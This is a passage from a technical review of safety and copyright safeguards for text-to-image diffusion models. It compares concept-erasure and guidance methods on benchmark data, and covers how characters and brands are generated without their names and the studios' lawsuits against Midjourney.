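| SLD, maximum | 39.5% | 22.4% | 38.1% | 8.9 s |
| SAFREE | 54.5% | 41.9% | 3.6% | 8.7 s |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 57.6% | 16.4% | 25.9% | 9.0 s |
| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 49.5% | 18.3% | 32.2% | 9.3 s |
| EBSG | 73.6% | 12.1% | 14.3% | 14.0 s |

Adding the Safe Denoiser cut clear violations by more than half, but most of the pictures it made safe also lost their subject. One would expect this side effect from subtracting an average of whole pictures. Safety-Guided Flow had the same problem, but worse. The safety rate alone does not show this, since it rose by only three points with the Safe Denoiser, or about 13 of 420 pictures.

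Kim, Kim and colleagues report state-of-the-art safety on CoPro and sampling that takes much less compute than existing methods. Kil and colleagues' timings support the claim about compute, with the Safe Denoiser adding only 0.3 seconds to SAFREE's runtime. The Safe Denoiser's benefit did not reliably extend to Stable Diffusion 3, where it lowered SAFREE's safety rate on I2P from 47.9% to 43.1%.

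TRCE, which edits cross-attention matrices, came closest to EBSG on I2P, with a safety rate of 64.8%. EBSG's weakest categories were illegal activity (46.7%) and self-harm (58.3%). For illegal activity, more pictures lacked relevant content (38.3%) than showed a clear violation (15.0%).

Excluding all seven categories at once barely changed EBSG's average, which was 73.1%, while SAFREE's fell from 54.5% to 41.9%. Assigning each location to one family probably limits the interference that *When Safety Collides* found between categories. EBSG's rates for some individual categories changed more, falling from 98.3% to 88.3% for sexual content and rising from 46.7% to 65.0% for illegal activity.

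EBSG also worked on newer models. On Stable Diffusion 3, it reached 65.0% on I2P, compared with 51.0% for RECE, the next-best safeguard. On FLUX.1-dev, it raised the rate from 50.2% to 80.5%, but no other safeguard was compared. Metaphorical prompts for violence remained hard on Stable Diffusion 3, where EBSG reached 23% and no other method exceeded 1%.

The method is slow because it needs about 11 network predictions per step instead of two. Using fewer steps saves much of that time. With 10 steps, EBSG took 2.8 seconds per image and had a safety rate of 60.2%, still above SAFREE with 50 steps. Too much strength causes what Kil and colleagues call anchor drift, where the picture turns into a generic version of the substitute and loses details the user asked for.

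### How much care a pack needs

To build each pack, Kil and colleagues gave a language model the concept's name and a few examples of violations, then lightly edited the families, keywords and substitutes it proposed. To find out how much the editing mattered, they built two cruder packs. One used the name of each family as its only keyword, and the other used one keyword and one substitute per family, straight from a language model. They also tested the full method with parts removed, and with the same settings for all categories instead of settings tuned for each. The table gives the safety rates.

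| Category | Edited pack | Family names only | Unedited, from language model | Families merged into one | Shared settings | No keyword map | No image map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 98.3% | 95.0% | 86.7% | 98.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Violence | 88.3% | 91.7% | 73.3% | 85.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 71.7% |
| Self-harm | 58.3% | 60.0% | 61.7% | 46.7% | 41.7% | 50.0% | 35.0% |
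| Shocking images | 93.3% | 93.3% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.0% |
| Illegal activity | 46.7% | 31.7% | 48.3% | 36.7% | 40.0% | 31.7% | 45.0% |
| Harassment | 63.3% | 58.3% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| Hate | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.0% | 58.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% | 55.0% |
| Average | 73.6% | 71.0% | 69.8% | 67.6% | 66.0% | 65.7% | 65.0% |

Editing added only two to four points on average, and both crude packs still beat TRCE. Tuning the settings added more, 7.6 points, so an operator with limited time should probably tune the thresholds and strength before editing the phrases.

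The crude packs do worse in some categories than their averages suggest. With family names alone, the safety rate for illegal activity was 31.7%, the same as with no safeguard. Labels such as "mugshot/prison" may be too vague to separate a crime from its setting. The language model's pack lost 15 points on violence but did slightly better than the edited pack on self-harm, illegal activity and hate. With 60 prompts per category, one image changes the score by 1.7 points, so the small differences mean little.

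Kil and colleagues describe only the wording of the two crude packs. If the example images stayed the same, the test shows that careful wording is unnecessary when the images are already good, but not whether carelessly chosen images would work.

Dividing the concept into four families added six points, mostly by keeping more pictures on topic. Pictures without relevant content fell from 19.8% with one family to 14.3% with four, while clear violations barely changed (12.6% with one, 12.1% with four). For violence, the merged pack had fewer clear violations than the divided one (1.7% compared with 5.0%), and for sexual content the division made no difference. Families thus seem to make the correction more precise without making it much stronger.

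The value of example images also depends on the category. Without the image map, the rate fell by 23 points for self-harm, 17 for violence and 12 for hate, but it didn't change for sexual content and rose slightly for harassment. Keywords are enough to locate a naked body, but a hateful or self-destructive scene often contains nothing that they name.

Kil and colleagues tested 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 images for two concepts to see how many a family needs. For sexual content, the safety rate was 98.3% at every number. For hate, it was 61.7% with one or two images, 63.3% with four and 65.0% with eight or more. With 60 prompts, going from one image to eight produced two more safe pictures, compared with four more when going from none to one.

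The team recommends giving each family in a pack its own visible theme, choosing substitutes that keep the harmless part of the scene, and picking images with little unrelated background. They didn't test these recommendations separately or remove a family to see whether the others would handle its content. If the pack has no family for a form of violence, the general word list might still switch the guidance on, but EBSG would then have to assign that violence to a family that fits badly, or find no region to correct.

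### Co-Erasing: 1 to 200 images

*One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes a larger test of how the number of images affects results. Its method, Co-Erasing, changes the model's weights. It builds on ESD, which fine-tunes a model to move away from its own prediction for a word such as "nudity", and adds pictures of the concept to the word. The original model generates these pictures from a simple prompt, and each training step uses one at random. An encoder converts the picture into four vectors, which enter the cross-attention layers alongside the 77 text vectors. The trained model runs without the pictures.

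Pictures also contain things that should stay, such as the trees around a church. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore filter each picture through the concept's name, using another attention layer that takes its queries from the picture and its keys and values from the name. According to the published formula, the layer outputs a weighted mix of the name's text vectors, with weights set by the picture, so it is not obvious how much visual detail survives.

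The team fine-tuned models with 1, 10, 50, 100 and 200 images and compared how well each removed the concept and preserved other pictures. For nudity, they judged 200 the best balance. They also used 200 for objects such as churches and parachutes, but only 50 for the styles of Van Gogh and Picasso. Since 200 was the largest number they tried, the test doesn't show whether more would help. Generating 200 images takes about three minutes on a consumer graphics card, so the number matters little when the model makes its own examples.

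Other tests in the same study varied the words and the source of the pictures. The table shows how often evasive prompts still produced nudity, and the FID for harmless captions.

| Description of nudity during fine-tuning | Success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 76.1% | 17.29 |
| 4 words | 58.5% | 17.22 |
| 7 words | 38.1% | 17.52 |
| 10 words | 29.7% | 17.83 |
| 1 word and unfiltered images | 32.6% | 22.98 |
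| Filtered images alone | 27.1% | 24.56 |
| 1 word and filtered images | 17.0% | 18.77 |
| 1 word and filtered images from the web | 33.9% | 23.89 |

Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that adding words eventually stops helping and that further improvement requires images, but the success rate was still falling at ten words. Ten words also did better than one word with unfiltered images and harmed picture quality much less. The best result combines words and images, but the study didn't test ten words together with images, so some of the advantage may come simply from describing the concept more fully.

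Images the model generated itself worked twice as well as images from a web collection of pornography and other sexual pictures. The researchers attribute this to generated images matching what the model has learned about the concept. The two sets may also differ in subject matter, because the web images need not show what the model generates for "a photo of nudity".

As further support for using images as the guide, the team showed that the pictures that slipped through were closer in CLIP's space to generated nude pictures than to the word "nudity". This is weak evidence because CLIP tends to place any two images closer together than an image and a text, a gap the paper discusses.

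The same pictures can help without fine-tuning. When Li, Xu and colleagues added image embeddings to SLD's written list, NudeNet's detections on I2P fell from 125 to 22, and FID rose only from 20.17 to 21.15. The fine-tuned version, Co-Erasing, may be much less useful outside nudity. In Kil and colleagues' test on I2P, its average safety rate was 34.5%, compared with 35.0% for the unprotected model.

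### How many images, and which ones

The number of reference images needed depends on their role. In EBSG, words supply the direction and images only help to find the region, so one image per family is enough for nudity and about eight for a less obvious concept such as hate. Detect-and-Guide located nudity with an embedding trained on eight pictures. The sets are larger when the images themselves define what to avoid. Co-Erasing used 50 for a painter's style and 200 for nudity. The Safe Denoiser has to represent every unsafe picture the model might draw through its reference set alone. Among these studies, the only published figure for its family of methods is 500 to 1,000 examples, and it comes from work on text.

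Covering a concept's different forms seems to matter more than the number of reference images. When Co-Erasing left parts of an object in a picture, Li, Xu and colleagues suspected that those parts had been missing from the reference images. They also had to add phrases such as "in the sky" to their prompt for parachutes because the plain prompt rarely produced one. Another hundred pictures from the same prompt would not have solved either problem. An operator would do better to list the visible forms of the concept, have the model generate a few examples of each, and discard any that don't show the concept.

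Reference images also appear to work better when they isolate the concept, since filtering in Co-Erasing and separate families in EBSG both preserved the rest of the picture. For broad concepts, images work best alongside words. A protected character varies less in appearance, so it is better suited to steering from reference images alone, as Negative Token Merging does.

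## Protected characters and brands: names, keywords and reference images

A protected character has a name and a fairly constant appearance, which seem to make it easy to blacklist. In the *T2I-RiskyPrompt* tests, a keyword list stopped nearly all plainly worded requests for cartoon characters. A list of names does much less against prompts that leave the name out. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that the words "videogame, plumber" are enough to produce Nintendo's Mario.

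### Characters without their names

Luxi He and colleagues chose 50 popular characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and SpongeBob. They ran most tests on Playground v2.5, an openly released image model, and some on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), PixArt-α, DeepFloyd IF, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and the video generator VideoFusion. They used GPT-4V to check each picture for copyrighted characters. Its labels matched the majority vote of six human judges on 82.5% of a sample of 200 pictures.

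Playground drew about 30 of the 50 characters recognizably when given only their names. Descriptions of about 60 words that omitted the name produced 21 to 24 characters, and five well-chosen keywords produced about 20. The model drew only 8 characters when one letter of the name was changed, and only 1 when three were changed. On this model, it is therefore much more important for a word list to cover ordinary words than misspelled names. DALL·E 3 refused prompts that named the characters but still drew some of them from descriptions.

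To find the ordinary words that evoke a character, the researchers had GPT-4 suggest 50 candidates and then ranked them. One ranking used the image model's own text encoder:

score(w) = cos(g(name), g(w))

where g averages the encoder's output vectors over the tokens of a word or name. Another ranking counted how many texts in a large collection contain both the name and the candidate. If 400 captions contain "Mario" and "plumber" and 150 contain "Mario" and "mustache", "plumber" ranks higher. For comparison, a language model also produced its own list of closely associated words.

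The most effective keywords usually came from counts in LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images. Counts in text-only collections worked less well, probably because image models learn from captions. The counts don't adjust for how common a word is in general, so "red" could outrank "plumber" while suggesting Mario far less. Limiting the count to GPT-4's 50 candidates reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

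### Rewriting, negative prompts and added keywords

He and colleagues then used the keywords as negative prompts to protect the characters. They also tested prompt rewriting, in which GPT-4 used an approximation of DALL·E's instructions to turn each request into a description of a different character.

The table shows how many of the 50 characters Playground drew, averaged over three runs. Fidelity is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows the character's general type, such as "a cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. The ten keywords are the top five from the text encoder and the top five from LAION captions.

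| Negative prompt | Name as prompt: characters | Fidelity | Rewritten prompt: characters | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 0.75 | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 0.74 | 17.3 | 0.80 |
| "Copyrighted character" and ten keywords | 23.3 | 0.72 | 7.0 | 0.81 |
| Character's name | 23.7 | 0.76 | 7.7 | 0.81 |
| Name and five caption keywords | 20.7 | 0.75 | 5.0 | 0.81 |
| Name and ten keywords | 20.7 | 0.72 | 4.3 | 0.81 |

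The general phrase "Copyrighted character" didn't help, presumably because few captions describe Mario that way. Adding ten keywords to that phrase worked about as well as using the character's name. Adding five caption keywords to the name gave most of the remaining improvement. The study didn't test ten keywords from a single ranking, so it doesn't show whether mixing the two rankings helps or whether ten words are better than five.

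Using the name as a negative prompt had little effect when the user's prompt was the same name. This is the most complete form of guidance collapse, because identical texts give identical predictions and the sampler follows the name without the usual exaggeration. Rewriting the user's prompt makes the two texts different again, which may be why combining rewriting with the negative prompt works much better than either alone.

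With prompt rewriting alone, 14 characters still appeared, partly because the rewritten prompts keep too much of the original character. One rewritten prompt for Mario asks for a red shirt, blue overalls, a bushy mustache and a red cap. Rewritten prompts that failed contained 0.67 of the top five caption keywords on average, compared with 0.39 for those that succeeded.

A picture of any cartoon mouse satisfies the fidelity measure, even if the user wanted Mickey Mouse, so good scores don't mean that users lose nothing. Rewriting prompts probably raised the score because longer prompts describe the general type of character in more detail.

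The combination also worked on the other open models. It reduced the number of characters generated from 33.0 to 1.7 on SDXL, from 33.7 to 2.0 on DeepFloyd IF and from 24.7 to 4.7 on PixArt-α, and fidelity stayed the same or rose slightly. On VideoFusion, the number fell less, from 28.3 to 11.3.

When the user's prompt didn't name the character, adding the name as a negative prompt cut the number of characters generated from 21.0 to 10.3 for prompts that described the character, and from 19.7 to 12.3 for prompts made of five caption keywords. Fidelity fell by at most 0.02. Negative prompting worked much better in *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025), a Rutgers University study of five characters on SDXL. Five human judges found the character in an average of 64% of the unprotected pictures, but in only 3% when its name was the negative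 prompt.

Much of this difference may come from the strength of the subtraction. The Rutgers team's rule subtracts 7.5 times the direction towards the name, while He and colleagues' guidance scale of 3 subtracts twice the prediction for the negative prompt. The stronger subtraction lowered the average CLIP score from 31.7 to 29.7. When the team subtracted only the part of the name's direction perpendicular to the user's request, the score recovered to 31.3, and the judges found the character in 2% of pictures.

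All these negative prompts depend on knowing which character to exclude, so He and colleagues tested two detectors on 200 descriptions of characters and 200 ordinary prompts. A language model caught 93.7% of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the ordinary prompts. A search through a database of character descriptions caught 91.3% and wrongly flagged 4.4%.

Because most real prompts have nothing to do with protected characters, even those error rates can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If 100 of 10,000 prompts would produce a protected character, the language model would catch about 94 of them and wrongly flag about 330 others. These false alarms matter little if they only add "Mario" to the negative prompt of a picture without Mario.

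### Negative Token Merging: pushing away from a picture

A reference image can show details that a list of keywords leaves out, such as the exact shape of a character's face. *Negative Token Merging* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses reference images during generation, without training the model. It compares the image being generated with one reference image, patch by patch, whereas the Safe Denoiser averages a whole set of unsafe images.

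Inside the transformer layers of the image network, each patch of the picture has its own vector, also called a token. The reference image supplies a second set of tokens. After each attention step, the method compares every token o of the new picture with all the reference tokens and selects the one with the highest cosine similarity, r. If that similarity is above a threshold τ, the method replaces o with

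o_new = (1 + α) · o − α · r

which is the same as o + α · (o − r). The strength α can change over the course of sampling. If no reference token is similar enough, o stays as it is.

For example, a patch that is turning into a red cap might have the token (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the reference image has a cap token (0.8, 0.6) and a glove token (0, 1). The cosine similarities are 0.96 and 0.80, so the cap is the match. With α = 0.5, the new token is (0.6, 0.8) + 0.5 × (−0.2, 0.2) = (0.5, 0.9), and its similarity to the reference cap falls to 0.91. The matching works even if the cap is in a different part of the picture than in the reference image.

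A mask keeps the reference image's background out of the comparison. The method adds log(m + 10⁻⁶) to each similarity, where m is 1 on the character and 0 elsewhere. This lowers a background patch's score by almost 14. Cosine similarity only ranges from −1 to 1, so the background never provides the match.

Like a negative prompt, the update pushes least where the copy is closest, because o − r is then close to zero.

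Singh and colleagues tested 50 characters on SDXL with prompts that didn't name them. They collected about 30 reference images per character and guided each picture away from the best match. They scored each picture by its highest similarity to any reference image other than the one used for guidance, using DreamSim, a visual similarity measure based on human judgments. They measured fidelity to the prompt with the same kind of question-answering score as He and colleagues.

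| Safeguard | Similarity to the character | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.766 | 0.913 |
| Name as negative prompt | 0.684 | 0.876 |
| Negative Token Merging | 0.703 | 0.906 |
| Both | 0.638 | 0.879 |

Negative Token Merging lowered similarity by 8%, slightly less than the negative prompt's 11%, but kept the picture closer to the request. Using both lowered similarity by 17%. The paper's abstract gives a reduction of 34.57%, which doesn't follow from these scores. The results are hard to compare with He and colleagues' counts because an average similarity doesn't show how often people would still recognize the character.

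The method adds less than 4% to the generation time, though that figure may not include choosing the reference image. DreamSim compares images with each other, so a service would probably need to generate a draft before it could choose the reference. Singh and colleagues also show examples on FLUX, which has no built-in negative prompt, but they measured similarity to characters only on SDXL.

### Brands without their logos

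Brands show the limits of relying on names even more clearly, because the user may want the product without the branding. *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (Malarz, Manjak and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test set of 1,759 prompts for 12 brands, including BMW, Nike, Apple and Coca-Cola. For each brand, about 50 prompts use its name and up to 100 use only indirect terms such as "German car". A safeguard should remove both the logo and the trade dress, a legal term for a product's distinctive look, such as the shape of a Coca-Cola bottle.

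A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, classified each picture as one of the 12 brands or "no brand". It recognized the intended brand in 49% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 62% from SDXL, 73% from FLUX.1-dev and 75% from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Older models often garble logos, which accidentally gave brand owners some protection that they no longer have with newer models.

Malarz and colleagues also painted out the logos in 99 generated pictures of BMWs. Qwen3-VL still identified the brand in every one, presumably from features such as the double grille. A safeguard that removes only the logo would fail this test.

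The next table shows how well some existing methods removed the brands. Similarity is the vision-language model's rating of how well each method preserved the object and layout, ignoring the logo. Prompt negation is apparently an instruction in the prompt to leave the brand out, and the other methods change the model's weights.

| Model | Method | Brand recognized before | Brand recognized after | Similarity |
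|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Prompt negation | 46.8% | 46.3% | 59.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | RECE | 43.8% | 7.9% | 23.7% |
| SDXL | Prompt negation | 58.4% | 57.8% | 69.8% |
| SDXL | ESD | 58.4% | 15.8% | 15.3% |
| SDXL | UCE | 53.7% | 32.0% | 65.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Prompt negation | 74.7% | 73.2% | 83.1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | EraseAnything | 69.7% | 57.7% | 71.2% |

Prompt negation barely affected the brand, and the methods that removed most brands also destroyed most of the picture. UCE on SDXL came closest to a useful compromise, but the brand was still recognizable in about a third of the pictures it produced.

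Malarz and colleagues' combined score is the average of similarity and the share of pictures with no recognizable brand. UCE has the highest score, at 67%. But unprotected SDXL would score 71%, because it is 100% similar to itself and shows no recognizable brand in 41.6% of pictures. On all three models, the unprotected version would score higher than any method tested, so the separate measures are more informative than the combined score.

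The test didn't include a method that steers with reference images. One such method, Negative Token Merging, could in principle steer a generated car away from a BMW's grille as well as its logo, but Singh and colleagues tested it on characters, not brands.

### What the studios want Midjourney to block

In a case now before a US court, Disney and Universal accuse Midjourney of generating endless unauthorized copies of characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions. In their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), filed in June, they argue that Midjourney could easily reject prompts that request their characters and screen the finished pictures. They point out that Midjourney already restricts violence and nudity, and that other services have introduced copyright protection.

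In its answer that August, Midjourney (2025) admitted to limiting violence and nudity but denied that it could treat copyright the same way. It argued that it cannot know whether a picture infringes without notice from the copyright owner and information about how someone uses the picture. Its examples of legitimate uses included non-commercial fan art, experimentation, and social commentary and criticism. It wanted the studios to report specific pictures through its takedown procedure.

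A detector can find nudity from the picture alone, but it can't tell from the picture whether a drawing of Darth Vader is a lawful parody or an unlicensed poster. A service can still block protected characters in every case, as DALL·E 3 tries to do when a prompt names one, but it will then refuse some lawful requests. Midjourney claims that dozens of its subscribers have email addresses at the studios suing it, and some of them might be entitled to draw the characters.

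Warner Bros. Discovery's *WBE v. Midjourney* (2025), filed that September, contains similar allegations about Superman and Batman. A list of names would not block some of the prompts it cites. One of these, according to IPWatchdog's *Warner Bros. Complaint Alleges Midjourney’s Copyright Infringement is ‘Systematic’ and ‘Willful’* (2025), is "classic comic book superhero battle", which allegedly produced the company's characters without naming any. Of the two measures Disney and Universal proposed, only screening the pictures would reliably deal with a prompt like this.

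The court has since consolidated the cases. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that Midjourney tried to narrow the claims in 2026, after the US Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for their customers' copyright infringement, and that the studios opposed this. In late September the two sides were still exchanging evidence. A magistrate judge approved a procedure that requires Midjourney to copy the training data for versions 4 to 8 into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). He and colleagues note that a Chinese court has already held an image service liable for generating the character Ultraman.

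### Shared traits and ambiguous names

Screening finished pictures requires a detector that can tell a copy from a look-alike. The Rutgers team tested this with 200 pictures for each of Iron Man, Batman, Spider-Man, Superman and Super Mario, some showing the character and others only resembling it. Human judges decided the difficult cases by majority vote, based on resemblance rather than legal analysis.

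The vision-language models found nearly all the copies but also flagged many look-alikes. Without examples, Claude 3.5 caught every copy, but only 42% to 64% of the pictures it flagged were copies. Copies apparently made up 41% to 64% of the set, so it must have flagged almost everything. GPT-4o mini did better with labelled examples, and 52% to 82% of its flags were correct.

GPT-4o mini's explanations for its false alarms cited a hat, mustache and overalls for Mario, a cape and muscular build for Superman, and a cape, mask and dark colours for Batman. Many unrelated characters have these traits. A negative prompt made of such keywords could cause a similar problem during generation by steering an ordinary plumber away from overalls or a new superhero away from capes. The fidelity score from He and colleagues wouldn't reveal this, because it checks only for the general type of character.

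These models date from 2024, and newer ones are better at related tasks but still unreliable. In Malarz and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL classified 91% of pictures correctly but detected a brand in 21% of those generated from generic prompts. Llava-1.5-13b, an older model, detected one in 54% of them on average across four wordings of the question.

Names can also be ambiguous. The 50 characters used by He and colleagues include Thor, who is also a Norse god, and Cinderella and Snow White, who come from folk tales. Blocking those names would also affect pictures unrelated to Marvel or Disney. Malarz and colleagues had to write "emirates_airline" in several methods because "Emirates" alone was ambiguous, and "Apple", "Puma" and "Monster" have the same problem. A longer entry such as "Apple laptop" is more precise but doesn't cover the company's phones.

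Even an unambiguous name can cover both protected and unprotected designs. When He et al. wrote in 2024, the original Mickey Mouse from *Steamboat Willie* was in the public domain, but the familiar version with white gloves was not. A blacklist entry for "Mickey Mouse" would block both, and what it should block changes as copyrights on later versions expire. Reference images could specify the protected version more precisely, but the two designs share so many features that steering the model away from one would probably alter the other.

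## The NetFive experiments: how the choice of concept and substitute affects other concepts

Excluding one concept can also change pictures of similar concepts, as with the two versions of Mickey Mouse. Operators need to know how far these side effects spread and whether choosing what the model draws instead can limit them. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) studied both questions on fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*.

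### Erasing one concept and testing the others

Their test set, NetFive, has 25 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To build it, the team generated 500 pictures of each group's main concept and used an image classifier to list the ten most likely labels for each picture. They chose the related concepts from the labels that appeared most often. The numbers show how many of the 500 lists included each related concept.

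| Group | Main concept | Related concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | English springer | Clumber spaniel (315), English setter (160), Blenheim spaniel (45), Border collie (39) |
| Vehicles | Garbage truck | Moving van (244), fire engine (188), ambulance (97), school bus (33) |
| Instruments | French horn | Bassoon (327), trombone (210), oboe (199), saxophone (38) |
| Buildings | Church | Monastery (445), bell cote (274), dome (134), library (17) |
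| Equipment | Cassette player | Polaroid camera (78), loudspeaker (51), typewriter keyboard (19), projector (9) |

Fine-tuning then erased one concept at a time by minimizing

‖ε_θ′(e) − ε_θ(t)‖² + ‖ε_θ′(n) − ε_θ(n)‖²

where θ stands for the original weights and θ′ for the new ones. The first term trains the model to respond to the excluded concept e as the original model responded to the substitute t. The second keeps its response to a neutral prompt n unchanged.

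After each erasure, the team generated 500 pictures of every NetFive concept and counted those in which the classifier had the right answer among its five best guesses. The damage to concept j from erasing concept e is the drop in that share:

Δ(e, j) = G₀(j) − G_e(j)

If the classifier recognized 98% of Border collies before the erasure of "English springer" and 70% afterwards, the damage would be 28 percentage points.

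Erasing English springers with an empty prompt as the substitute reduced their recognition to zero. Recognition of the other dogs also fell, while recognition of most vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment hardly changed. Erasing other concepts also strongly damaged those close to the erased concept and had little effect elsewhere. The damage was not symmetric, so testing how erasing A affects B does not show how erasing B affects A.

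The exceptions were "bell cote", a small structure that holds church bells, and "oboe". Recognition of both fell whichever concept the team erased. Even erasing "Taylor Swift", "Van Gogh", "gun" or "nudity" harmed them, though it had little effect on the rest of NetFive. The original model already drew both poorly, with recognition of roughly 60% to 80%, and one of its "oboe" pictures shows a man with no oboe. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the exceptions were "bell cote" and "projector".

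The scoring may exaggerate this contrast. If the classifier finds a concept in nearly every picture, the pictures can get much worse before the concept drops out of the top five guesses, while a poorly drawn concept has no such margin. The pattern was less clear when Bui and colleagues counted only the classifier's best guess, and they acknowledge weak effects on distant concepts.

Damage also spread further when they erased several concepts at once. In a later test, they erased five of ten dissimilar objects, which include a golf ball, a parachute and a church. With ESD, recognition of the other five fell from 97.6% to 56.1%. The evidence that damage stays local is therefore strongest when only one concept is erased, and a long blacklist may do wider harm.

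### Seven substitutes for the same concept

The team next erased the main concept of each group seven times, with a different substitute each time.

| Substitute | Example | Erasure | Effect on related concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "Garbage truck" to "waste collection vehicle" | Weakest | Smallest |
| Close relative (two tested) | "English springer" to "Clumber spaniel" | Effective | Smallest among substitutes that erase well |
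| General term | "English springer" to "dog" | Slightly weaker in some groups | Some damage remains |
| Unrelated concept (two tested) | – | Effective | About the same as an empty prompt |
| Empty prompt | "" | Effective | Clear damage |

Replacing a concept with a synonym barely changes the model, so it does little harm to other concepts but also erases little of the target. An unrelated or empty substitute greatly changes the model's response, and nearby concepts change with it. The close relative gave the best result in all five groups, presumably because it requires only a small change but still produces a different object.

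The result for general terms is more surprising. Bui and colleagues had expected "dog" to be a gentle substitute for "English springer", but it still harmed the generation of other dogs. General terms also erased the target concepts slightly less effectively. The team reports scores of 83% for "truck", 91% for "musical instrument horn" and 78% for "audio device", which appear to be the drops in recognition of the erased concept.

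A closely related substitute can be harmless, as when one spaniel replaces another, but replacing a celebrity with a similar-looking one would create a new problem. Later work still often uses general terms as substitutes. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) lets the user choose the substitute, and its experiments replace celebrities with "person", nudity with "dressed person" and Mickey Mouse with "cartoon".

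Some methods don't need a replacement. *TEA* (2026) fine-tunes the text encoder to move unsafe prompts across a boundary, and it uses safe prompts only to mark the other side of that boundary. Erasure still worked when *TEA* switched from safe prompts that named safe clothing to ones that just left out the nudity, such as "woman standing at the beach".

### A substitute learned partway

Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025), in *SuMa*, tested the same trade-off with learned vectors, rather than words, as substitutes. They ran textual inversion on pictures of the excluded concept, starting from the word "toy". Early vectors produce something general, such as a toy cat for Grumpy Cat, and later ones come closer to the concept. SuMa saves an early vector as the substitute and the final one as the excluded concept, repeats this over several rounds, and fine-tunes the model to map the final vectors onto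 the space spanned by the early ones.

The table shows how often a newly learned embedding could bring the erased concept back, and the FID for ordinary captions. The erased concepts were three objects (English springers, garbage trucks and golf balls) and three characters (Grumpy Cat, Mickey Mouse and R2D2).

| Substitute | Objects: recovered | FID | Characters: recovered | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
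| Vector at step 30 | 9% | 19.11 | 17% | 23.96 |
| Vector at step 50 | 12% | 18.33 | 17% | 22.34 |
| Vector at step 70 | 56% | 17.32 | 83% | 17.74 |
| General word | 18% | 18.27 | 15% | 23.34 |

At step 70 the substitute was too close to the concept to erase it, much like a synonym. At step 30 it was farther away than necessary and reduced image quality somewhat. Nguyen and colleagues chose step 50, but a general word did almost as well, so the learned substitute offers only a small advantage here. FID on ordinary captions also captures little of the damage to similar concepts that NetFive measures.

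### Adaptive Guided Erasure

Choosing a close relative by hand is slow for a long blacklist, so Bui and colleagues automated the choice in Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE). During fine-tuning, AGE looks for the substitute that makes the following sum as large as possible, then changes the weights to make it smaller:

min over θ′, max over t: ‖ε_θ′(e) − ε_θ(t)‖² + λ · ‖ε_θ′(t) − ε_θ(t)‖²

The first term is small for a synonym because the model responds to a synonym much as it does to the excluded concept, so the search avoids synonyms. The second term measures how far fine-tuning has altered the model's response to the substitute. If damage is local, this term is largest for close relatives. When AGE then adjusts the weights, the first term erases the excluded concept and the second repairs the model's response to the substitute.

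Suppose the excluded concept is "garbage truck" and λ is 1, as in the experiments. The two terms might be 0.1 and 0.5 for "waste collection vehicle", 0.5 and 0.4 for "moving van", and 0.7 and 0.05 for "golf ball". The sums are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.75, so AGE would pick "moving van". With the first term alone, it would pick "golf ball". AGE searches only the 100 vocabulary entries whose embeddings are most similar to the excluded concept's.

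Testing every entry at each step would be expensive, so AGE learns a mixture:

t = w₁ · t₁ + w₂ · t₂ + … + w₁₀₀ · t₁₀₀

Here t₁ to t₁₀₀ are the entries' text embeddings. The weights w start equal and add up to 1. The Gumbel-softmax function calculates them from learned scores. At the low setting used here, it gives most of the weight to a few entries. Each training step updates the scores once to raise the sum and the model once to lower it.

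A mix of two embeddings doesn't always produce a picture that mixes the two concepts. As the team increased the share of "church" in a blend with "English springer", the picture changed gradually. With "Border collie", it switched abruptly between shares of 40% and 50%.

### What AGE preserves and what it misses

The main test used the ten dissimilar objects. Each of four runs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 erased five objects and preserved the other five. The test compared AGE with methods including Concept Ablation, which redirects a concept to a general term, and AP, an earlier method from the same group. "Erased" is the share of pictures in which the erased object was not among the classifier's top five guesses.

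| Method | Erased | Preserved, top five guesses | Preserved, best guess | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4% | 97.6% | 78.0% | 16.1 |
| ESD | 88.9% | 56.1% | 41.2% | 17.9 |
| UCE | 100% | 49.5% | 23.4% | 19.1 |
| Concept Ablation | 96.8% | 66.5% | 44.2% | 16.6 |
| MACE | 97.6% | 72.8% | 47.4% | 16.9 |
| AP | 96.1% | 79.9% | 55.2% | 16.3 |
| AGE | 95.7% | 95.6% | 73.6% | 16.1 |

AGE erased slightly less but preserved other objects much better. Its lead was smaller on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where it preserved 83.4% of the other objects by the top-five measure, compared with 75.5% for ESD.

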